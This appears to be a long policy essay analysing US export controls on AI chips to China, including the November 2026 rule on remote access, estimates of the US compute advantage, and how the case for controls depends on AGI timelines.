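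US licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026 show approvals for nearly 900,000 chips, but officials testified that shipments had been minimal. A licence only permits a seller to ship up to a certain quantity. The customer still has to order the chips, the laboratory has to test them, and Chinese authorities have to let them in. Beijing has discouraged purchases because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Singh reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had lost access to China's domestic market (*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Deliveries are therefore a better basis than approvals for estimating China's computing power, though some unused approvals could still lead to deliveries if Beijing changed its position.

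### How Washington's view of AI changed in 2026

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By the spring of 2026, Platformer reports, the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release. The reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that the government regarded it as a security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

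By then, Sacks had left his post for a seat on an advisory council. Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, predicted a push for tighter chip controls. Tighter controls did follow, but that doesn't show that Mythos caused them.

The alarm over Mythos was about a model that already existed, so it strengthened the case for controls based on today's AI. Officials could react to it without changing their forecasts of AGI. Mythos may also have persuaded some of them that AGI was closer, but the measures they discussed in the spring don't depend on that.

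In US rules from late 2026, "super intelligence" usually just means AI, so the term is poor evidence that a rule rests on expectations of AGI. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he objected that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as covering the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, which includes machines that make ordinary predictions and recommendations.

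### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced the next rule on 15 November under a headline about "American Super Intelligence Technology", and the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS said it was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The announcement contains no forecast of AGI.

The rule closes a gap that had grown since 2023. In October of that year BIS required licences for chips exported to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether this included renting the chips' computing power to a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers.

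Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, BIS treats the exporter as knowing that the centre exceeds the limit, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

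The controls also apply after the chips are delivered. A data centre that starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if the chips stay where they are. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the buyer intends to use them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

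### Was it shorter timelines or evidence of evasion?

Most of the evidence points to evasion. BIS chose the five countries because they presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American agencies were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company that they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia were investigating whether servers sent to Malaysia had been sent on elsewhere. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that four Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. His claim is weaker evidence than an official investigation, and renting chips abroad could explain it as well as smuggling.

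China had also come to rent a significant amount of computing power. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If those estimates are roughly right, controlling only shipments into China would leave much of that computing power unrestricted. That would be a reason to control remote access too, whether the aim was to hinder the Chinese military or to win a race to AGI.

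The rule's omissions are more revealing. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control on the weights of powerful models. A government worried mainly that China would reach AGI first would have had good reason to keep that control, since China could steal an advanced model's weights instead of training its own. The National Law Review points out that the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. That omission may reflect the limits of export law more than officials' priorities. BIS will also judge applications case by case, although it could have chosen to refuse them by default. Holland & Knight's list of the rule's main provisions includes no change to the January policy on H200s.

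The threshold is harder to interpret. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, 12 million units of processing performance equal 750,000 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in the old AI Diffusion Rule, would take more than four years, even if every chip worked at its theoretical maximum. The limit therefore covers many customers who couldn't train a leading model with what they rent. But a low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large amount of compute from many small contracts, so officials might choose one to slow China's progress towards AGI. The only notable exemption, for systems that recommend products or content, suggests that officials cared about what customers do with the compute as well as how much they rent.

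BIS announced its rule five days after Lifland and colleagues published their shortened AGI forecasts on 10 November. The rule ran to 132 pages and companies had long expected it, so the forecasts cannot have prompted it. Officials could have come to expect AGI sooner before then, perhaps because of unpublished evidence or the spring's experience with Mythos. But no official has publicly linked the rule to an earlier date for AGI.

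Evidence of evasion doesn't fully explain the timing either, since officials had known about renting for years. Morrison Foerster mentions two other pressures, worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would soon scrutinise the administration's record. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which the law firm WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who prevailed may have been more worried about advanced AI than those they overruled, and that worry could have helped the rule through, but this is a guess, while the evidence of renting and diversion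 is public.

If this reading is right, a forecast that AGI will arrive later would not by itself remove the stated case for the November rule, because officials would still have reason to close the gap as long as they wanted to restrict direct sales. They would need the forecast to decide how strict the underlying chip restrictions should be.

### What Congress has and hasn't passed

The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law by 18 November.

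BIS now says that some of this renting has needed a licence since 2023. It counts chips as exported "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) had reminded exporters that sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence. Applying the 2023 rule to rented compute goes further, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

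The Chip Security Act would deal with smuggling more directly by requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Congress often attaches such measures to the annual defence authorisation bill. The Korea Times reported in mid-November that senators were still considering proposals on chip tracking, licence reviews and bringing allies' restrictions into line, so the act had not yet passed, either in that bill or separately. If it is not law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

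## What chip controls gain if AGI comes soon

A chip control helps the United States reach AGI before China only if it weakens Chinese models before AGI arrives. Under such a control, Chinese companies get fewer chips, so their stock of compute grows more slowly. They then train fewer or smaller models and run fewer copies of them, and their best model comes later or is worse. Each step takes time, and the shortest AGI timelines leave little of it.

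### From fewer chips to weaker models

Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, estimated in 2025 that it takes 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. He therefore expects chip controls to affect new models after roughly one to two years. Controls have an earlier effect on how many copies of its existing models a company can run, because it can run them on new chips as soon as the chips are installed.

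Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect, because a factory that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones. Since 2019 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has had no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Grunewald thinks the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023. By his estimate, machine controls introduced in 2025 would start to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030. The delay for controls on memory chips and chip-design software is probably somewhere in between.

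Even a short control can affect a country's total compute, because the stock is growing so fast. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, by the end of 2025, Blackwell chips would provide about 65% of the worldwide computing power from Nvidia's two latest generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia had released Blackwell only that year. A country that missed that one year of purchases would have missed most of the modern compute its rivals owned by the end of it.

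A company that is short of chips can choose what to give up. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. A Chinese company could therefore protect its next big training run by cutting experiments or serving fewer customers. That model might look almost unaffected, but the one after it would suffer because the company would have fewer tested ideas and less revenue.

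### How large the compute advantage is

IFP compares how much computing power the United States and China would gain from AI chips produced in 2026, measured by processing performance. If China got no American AI chips that year, legally or through smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. If the United States allowed unlimited sales of H200s, it would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. These figures assume that the United States and its allies keep restricting the machines China needs to make its own chips.

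The figure rises from 21 to 49 if American companies calculate with four bits per number instead of eight on chips that can do so, which is faster but less accurate. A B300, the best Blackwell chip, is three times as fast with four bits as with eight, whereas H200s and Huawei's chips can't do four-bit calculations. IFP counts about 70% of American production as capable of them, so full use would multiply American compute by 0.3 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, which is close to the ratio of 49 to 21. In December 2025 IFP knew of no leading company that trained models with four-bit calculations at scale.

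The range for unlimited H200 sales is wider still, because it also depends on how many chips China would buy and whether making them would take factory capacity away from American customers. IFP modelled nine scenarios. In each, China spends as much as it would have spent on Blackwell chips, its government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies, and smugglers bring in some Blackwells. A dollar spent on H200s buys 70% as much training compute as a dollar spent on B300s if everyone uses eight-bit arithmetic, but only 20% if American companies use four-bit. The American advantage ranges from 1.3 to 4.0 times in the eight-bit case (the study's summary gives 1.2 as the low end) and from 2.1 to 6.7 times in the four-bit case.

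The ratio changes so much because China produces little compute of its own. Suppose the United States gains 40 units of compute in a year and China makes 1. Selling China another 9 reduces the ratio from 40 to 4, or to about 3 if those 9 units come out of America's 40. Small errors in estimating Chinese production also change the ratio a lot, so a ratio of 49 is much less certain than it looks.

The number of chips sold therefore matters more than the type. IFP calculates that an H200 training cluster would cost a Chinese company about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. Phillips-Robins thinks that sales of a couple of hundred thousand H200s would leave America with a large advantage, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented. That would not be true of sales of several million.

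Neither of IFP's ranges matches what has happened in 2026. Few H200s had reached China by the spring, but China has obtained American compute through smuggling and renting, which the 21-to-49 estimate excludes. The actual US advantage in new compute is presumably below that range.

Other measures give different ratios. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites two of those in the table.

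| What is compared | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 5 times | Segal |
| Compute produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21–49 times | IFP |
| Compute produced in 2026, with unlimited H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 times | IFP |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 times | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2027 | 50 times | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
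| Compute available to each country's AI sector if the US tightens its controls | About 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic |

The ratio of US to Chinese chips can be much higher for one year's production than for all the chips in use, because China bought many Nvidia chips before the October 2023 export rules. Production figures are better for predicting where the two countries will be in a few years, and figures for chips in use are better for explaining the models they have now.

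### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Despite America's advantage in compute, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

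Moonshot's Kimi K3 did even better on some tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind comparisons of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers, at roughly 40% lower cost. But these tests cover only some abilities and only released models. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came partly from unreleased models, so the gap between the best systems on each side may be larger than it appears in public rankings.

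Even a large compute advantage gives a fairly short lead, partly because the whole field moves fast. Amodei guessed in the DeepSeek essay that training a model of a given ability was becoming about four times cheaper each year. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter every year, that Chinese companies know these methods, and that their compute doubles annually. Their effective compute then grows eightfold a year. If the American advantage is a factor of R, Chinese companies need log R / log 8 years to match today's best American model. That is about 9 months for an advantage of 5, 13 months for 10, and 23 months for 50.

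The growth rates are rough and the calculation leaves a lot out, but it shows that a tenfold compute advantage can mean a lag of about a year, even if nobody cheats. It also shows diminishing returns to controls, since raising the advantage from tenfold to fiftyfold adds less than a year to the lag.

Copying can shorten the lag further. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that spares Chinese companies from building their own training data. Distillation probably helps a company stay close behind more than it helps it overtake, since it requires a better model to copy.

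Smuggling also adds to China's compute. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 125,000 chips, which is enough to train a competitive model but far short of the millions he expected the most advanced AI to need.

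Renting chips abroad may be more important. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress separately estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

Claims about which chips trained a model are hard to check. In early 2025 DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips of three types, some of which it could have bought legally. Amodei said he couldn't be certain the report was true, and Nvidia said DeepSeek had fully complied with export controls. Anthropic has since cited government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a later model on banned chips. If those reports are right, the model is weak evidence that China can do without American hardware.

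Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that AI progress depends less and less on raw computing power, and credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. Anthropic replies to arguments like this that companies need compute to discover more efficient methods, and that those with more chips gain more from them. These points can both be true. A new method helps the company with the most chips more than its competitors, but if the method becomes public, competitors can use it without paying for the experiments behind it, and they benefit most when that happens quickly.

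There is good evidence that a shortage of chips still limits Chinese developers. Phillips-Robins notes that the developers consistently call it their main constraint. They may exaggerate to persuade Beijing to allow more imports, but Alibaba and Tencent have also reportedly pressed for access to H200s, which they would be unlikely to do if they had no use for them.

### Amodei's case for controls on a short timeline

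In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. This is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. He wrote that American companies would certainly have enough chips, but that only well-enforced export controls could prevent China from getting them too.

He wrote that if China got the chips, both China and the United States would have extremely capable AI, and China might use its industrial base and its ability to direct talent and money towards the military to take a commanding lead. If China didn't get them, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might be able to make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

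Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from mid-2026, that this level of AI was likely if scaling laws held for another year or two, which is slightly later than he had expected before. A delay that short doesn't weaken the argument and may strengthen it, because existing controls have more time to reduce China's compute.

Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But its CEO, Dario Amodei, is probably sincere, because he has attacked Nvidia's sales to China even though Nvidia, as Semafor points out, is a major investor in Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His argument holds only if a lead of months matters, catching up is hard and China is trying to build AGI.

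### Whether a lead of months matters

A lead of a few months can matter in cybersecurity, even with a model that falls short of AGI. The best example so far is Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, given early access to the model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese company had built a similar model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

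They may not matter as much elsewhere. Anthropic expects a government to be able to put a new AI capability to military use within weeks. That may be true of hacking tools, but an army also has to build drones and train people to work with them. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is well short of three years.

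Amodei gave a more modest version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects one or more periods in which AI gives whoever is ahead a large national security advantage. He thinks countries will then negotiate, openly or not, over the rules for a world with very powerful AI, and he wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position. He accepts that "the other side is always catching up", so this version requires only that democracies have a lead when they need it.

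Patel doubted that such a moment would come. Three years earlier he had questioned Amodei on the assumption that a decisive moment would arrive within two or three years, but by 2026 AI had just kept improving and spreading. This is a reasonable objection to confident predictions of a single turning point, although three years without one are limited evidence about AI much more capable than any that existed then.

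A lead may also make conflict less likely. Amodei told Patel that two evenly matched countries are more likely to fight, because each might believe it would win. But a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act before it does. Amodei says that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would provoke those governments to act early. The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to a policy that aims at a commanding and lasting lead. A more limited lead could at least give American companies room to slow down for safety.

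### Whether catching up is hard

Ord's point that a lag matters more once AI speeds up its own development applies to countries too. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, six months bring as much progress as about 11 months did before. If a Chinese company can't speed up its own research in the same way, the lag in months will also grow.

Once AI systems do most AI research, a country with ten times as much compute as another can run about ten times as many copies of them, even if both countries' models are equally good. Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, has made this point about AI agents in general. A compute advantage that produces only a small difference between models today could then produce a much larger one.

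The advantage from chip controls depends on American companies keeping their best models and ideas to themselves. Anthropic says that Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own research. If those companies could still use the best American models, their research would speed up too, and much of the advantage would disappear.

Events since January 2025 count somewhat against Amodei's view. He wrote then that several companies could produce good reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true". He also expected export controls to widen the gap between the US and China in the next generation of clusters. Eighteen months later the Chinese model Kimi K3 was at or near the top of some rankings.

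Chinese companies may have kept up mainly by smuggling, renting and copying, in which case the controls were too weak and closing the loopholes could gain a lot. If they instead relied mainly on their own talent and efficiency, compute matters less than Amodei thought and tighter controls would gain less. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a partial test of these explanations, provided that BIS enforces it. If renting was important, the gap between Chinese and American models should grow over the following two years.

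### Whether China is racing for AGI

Chinese companies are clearly competing to build the best models, but it is less certain whether the government has made AGI a priority. Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to lead in AI and says the party has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. That is only a fraction of what the four largest American spenders on data centres planned to invest in 2026 alone. Anthropic also writes that Beijing's "AI+" programme gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and the state, which would make sense even for a government that expected AGI to take decades.

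China's policy on imported chips is stronger evidence against an all-out race. A government that expected AGI within two years, and believed that compute would decide who got there first, should have wanted every H200 it could buy. Beijing instead discouraged purchases, and its regulators had earlier banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP says the authorities also made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips, and that the company failed to complete a training run as a result. If so, they were willing to delay a leading model for the sake of self-sufficiency.

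Beijing may have had other reasons, such as distrust of American hardware or an expectation that its companies could rent and smuggle enough compute. China's military is interested in AI, and Anthropic reports that the military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But none of this requires believing that AGI is near.

Controls could still be useful if the Chinese government isn't racing to reach AGI, because a Chinese company might reach it anyway and the state could take over its work. But the controls would prevent a smaller danger, and they might convince Beijing that it should race.

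### Are new controls already too late?

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, argued in 2025 that policies to control chip production make little sense on any timeline. If AI takes off before about 2028, new factories and power plants will come too late to affect who has the chips. If progress is gradual, chips will go to whoever pays most, much as Russian oil does despite sanctions, and the countries that use AI best will benefit most.

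Wildeford replied that timelines don't divide neatly into short and long. He considers it much less likely that China will catch up in chipmaking before 2035 than after, so controls could matter a great deal if AGI arrives before then. Controls also don't have to stop every chip to be useful. Sanctions on Russian oil are leaky, but they forced Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the market price.

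Manheim agreed that where chips are located could matter if AGI is two to six years away, but he expected Chinese companies to get around the controls by smuggling or renting chips. Grunewald answered that renting is a poor substitute for owning because AI companies want control over how their clusters are set up, Chinese privacy law makes it harder to use computers abroad, and the United States could cut off access whenever it chose. The United States has since used part of that power through the November rule.

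Grunewald also distinguished controls on chips from controls on chipmaking machines, based on the delays described above. Manheim accepted that chip controls introduced in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, and said he had "updated substantially" towards Grunewald's view of renting. He concluded that export controls on chips probably would matter, even if policies on where to make chips would not. But he still thought controls on machines would be irrelevant if AGI arrives in 2029 or 2030, because they would only start to reduce the supply of chips in 2030. He also still doubted that the controls were worth the conflict they cause, because if AI takes off very soon, global cooperation to prevent a loss of control may be more important than a lead in hardware.

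Since that exchange, the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier, which makes Manheim's original objection stronger for new measures. Given Grunewald's delays, a chip control introduced in November 2026 would start to affect new Chinese models between late 2027 and spring 2029. It would probably come too late to influence a race that ended in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely. If AGI arrives in October 2032, Metaculus' median date, the control would have had at least three years to work. A new control on machines would start to matter only around 2031.

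If AGI arrives in 2027, most of the benefit of chip controls will come from those the United States has had since 2022 and from keeping them in place. New H200 sales to China would take a year or more to produce better Chinese models, but they would let China run more copies of its models within 6 to 12 months.

Cutting off rented compute works faster than any other control because the chips are already installed and running. Some Chinese companies could lose access as early as February 2027, when the November rule's 90-day grace period ends. If renting supplies a quarter of China's AI compute and BIS refuses every licence, the American advantage in compute would rise by about a third, for example from 9 times China's total to 12 times. The effect will be smaller if BIS approves many applications or Chinese companies find other suppliers. If AGI arrives in 2027, enforcing this rule is therefore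 more urgent than adding new controls on machines.

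## What chip controls cost if AGI comes late

If AGI is more than ten years away, chip controls could strengthen the industry they were meant to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones instead. Chinese chipmakers spend the money on research and factories, and they learn from customers who would otherwise have ignored them. Within a decade, their chips are good and plentiful enough that an American ban deprives China of little, and American suppliers have lost the Chinese market. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* describes how Nvidia's sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would prevent this by depriving its Chinese rivals of the revenue they need to catch up.

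*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, compares this argument with the case for strict controls and doesn't choose between them. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, a shortage of chips will limit how much AI China can run, even if China copies the best models. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the controls may mainly reduce Nvidia's revenue and speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. The brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thinks the restrictions will make China win in the long term unless AI "does something in the short-term".

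ICLE's main example of a sceptic is the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, he proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting TSMC make chips for Huawei, while closing the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking machines. His main concern was Taiwan, not the date of AGI, but he also thought the ban was forcing China to develop an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers have relied on. Under his plan, Chinese buyers would have less reason to choose Huawei, and Huawei's existing manufacturer would find it harder to improve. He later conceded in Stratechery that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake".

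### How far China's chip industry has come

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. In *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Baptista and Pan give figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, and had 28%. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share was roughly 64% a year earlier. They also imply that Nvidia's competitors together nearly doubled their shipments, while the whole market grew by about 5%. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Huawei already outsells Nvidia in China, though he admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

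Huawei also expects its revenue from AI chips to grow 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* in Dossier, a partisan newsletter. If revenue then grew at half that rate, 30% a year, it would reach about $20 billion in 2028 and $165 billion in 2036. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a protected market matters much more over ten years than over two.

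Chinese companies have also gained software experience that money alone can't buy. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has released tools that make them easier for other developers to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on Xu's remarks. Huawei's chip design arm says CUDA matters less to leading AI companies than it did two years ago. It has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's work partly supports the claim.

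Huawei's chips are still much worse than Nvidia's. In testimony on the Hudson Institute's website, David Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* in December 2025 that the H200 was better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters of a year (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), so McGuire's two years may prove slightly too long.

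Huawei has more trouble making enough chips than finding customers. Xu says the company can't meet demand even within China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei also obtained about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company, enough to match roughly a million of Nvidia's H100s. Huawei sales figures that include those dies overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

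The shortage weakens the protected-market argument for now. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, banning the H200 brings it few additional sales, though higher prices under a ban may still help it pay for expansion. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer on which Huawei relies, expects a severe shortage of factory capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028. Once the shortage ends, losing customers to Nvidia could hurt Huawei much more.

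SMIC's expansion depends on its lithography machines. It still has no EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips with an older type that needs several passes to print fine circuits. Gregory Allen, whom ICLE cites, says the controls have kept SMIC's output of 7-nanometre wafers in the low tens of thousands a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. Thompson assumed that SMIC wouldn't progress much further until a Chinese company developed EUV. Huawei disagrees and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, but nobody has shown that its method can do this at scale.

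China's own machine makers are improving. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that lithography machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. But these are "dry" machines, which are less advanced than the immersion machines SMIC needs for its best chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese hardware has been catching up on many measures, but that the machine controls still make mass production more expensive.

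How long an export restriction matters also depends on which chips it covers. Huawei may match Nvidia's H200 before the end of the decade, and a ban on that chip would stop mattering once Huawei could make enough of its own. A ban that always covered Nvidia's latest chip would matter for longer, because Nvidia keeps improving too. The long-timeline argument is therefore considerably stronger against controls on older chips.

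### What American suppliers lose

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, valued China's AI chip market at $50 billion. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede that market. Sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, have been far smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping.

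Beijing is responsible for much of this loss. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved large imports (published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Even at $20,000 a chip, Amodei's figure for the Hopper family, the stockpile would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. So either Nvidia hadn't yet booked most of those chips as sales or the sources overstated their number.

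Some Chinese companies still want to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. The cards' combined list price exceeds $35 billion, though some of the orders may not be delivered.

For the moment Nvidia can also sell its chips elsewhere. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that orders from other customers were so large that the rule wouldn't affect total revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which ICLE cites, found that American makers of chipmaking machines also replaced their lost Chinese orders with orders from other customers within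 a few quarters.

These replacements depend on a shortage that may not last. If AGI comes late and investors lose patience, Nvidia could have chips to spare and no Chinese customers to buy them. American suppliers would then lose the most money from the controls in the case where the controls had gained the least.

Nvidia's loss may benefit other American companies. The Washington Post opinion piece *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* points out that limits on chip sales hurt chip designers but help American cloud companies, because their Chinese competitors have less computing power to rent out. Cloud companies' margins are often higher than the 25% the government charges on chip sales. Nvidia's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of what the controls cost the American economy.

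### Would China have done this anyway?

China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Thompson wrote that China was already investing heavily in chips and that the ban would spur it on. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites industry observers who say the shift to Chinese chips is now "irreversible" whatever Washington does. State media would probably say this whether or not it was true, since it suggests the controls are pointless.

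Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly thinks that China "buys today to learn today" and intends to build its own products later. If she is right, selling chips to China won't make it give up on building its own. Sales might still slow that effort, because Chinese companies and their government want different things. Huawei's order through a proxy suggests that even Huawei preferred Taiwanese manufacturing when it could get it.

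Restrictions seem to have changed how companies behaved and how hard Beijing pushed them. According to ServerNews, Chinese officials began emergency efforts to move companies to domestic chips after Washington banned the H20 in April 2025. By the time Trump approved the H200, it was too late to win back their confidence. So the controls probably sped up a policy China would have followed anyway, though it's hard to say by how many years.

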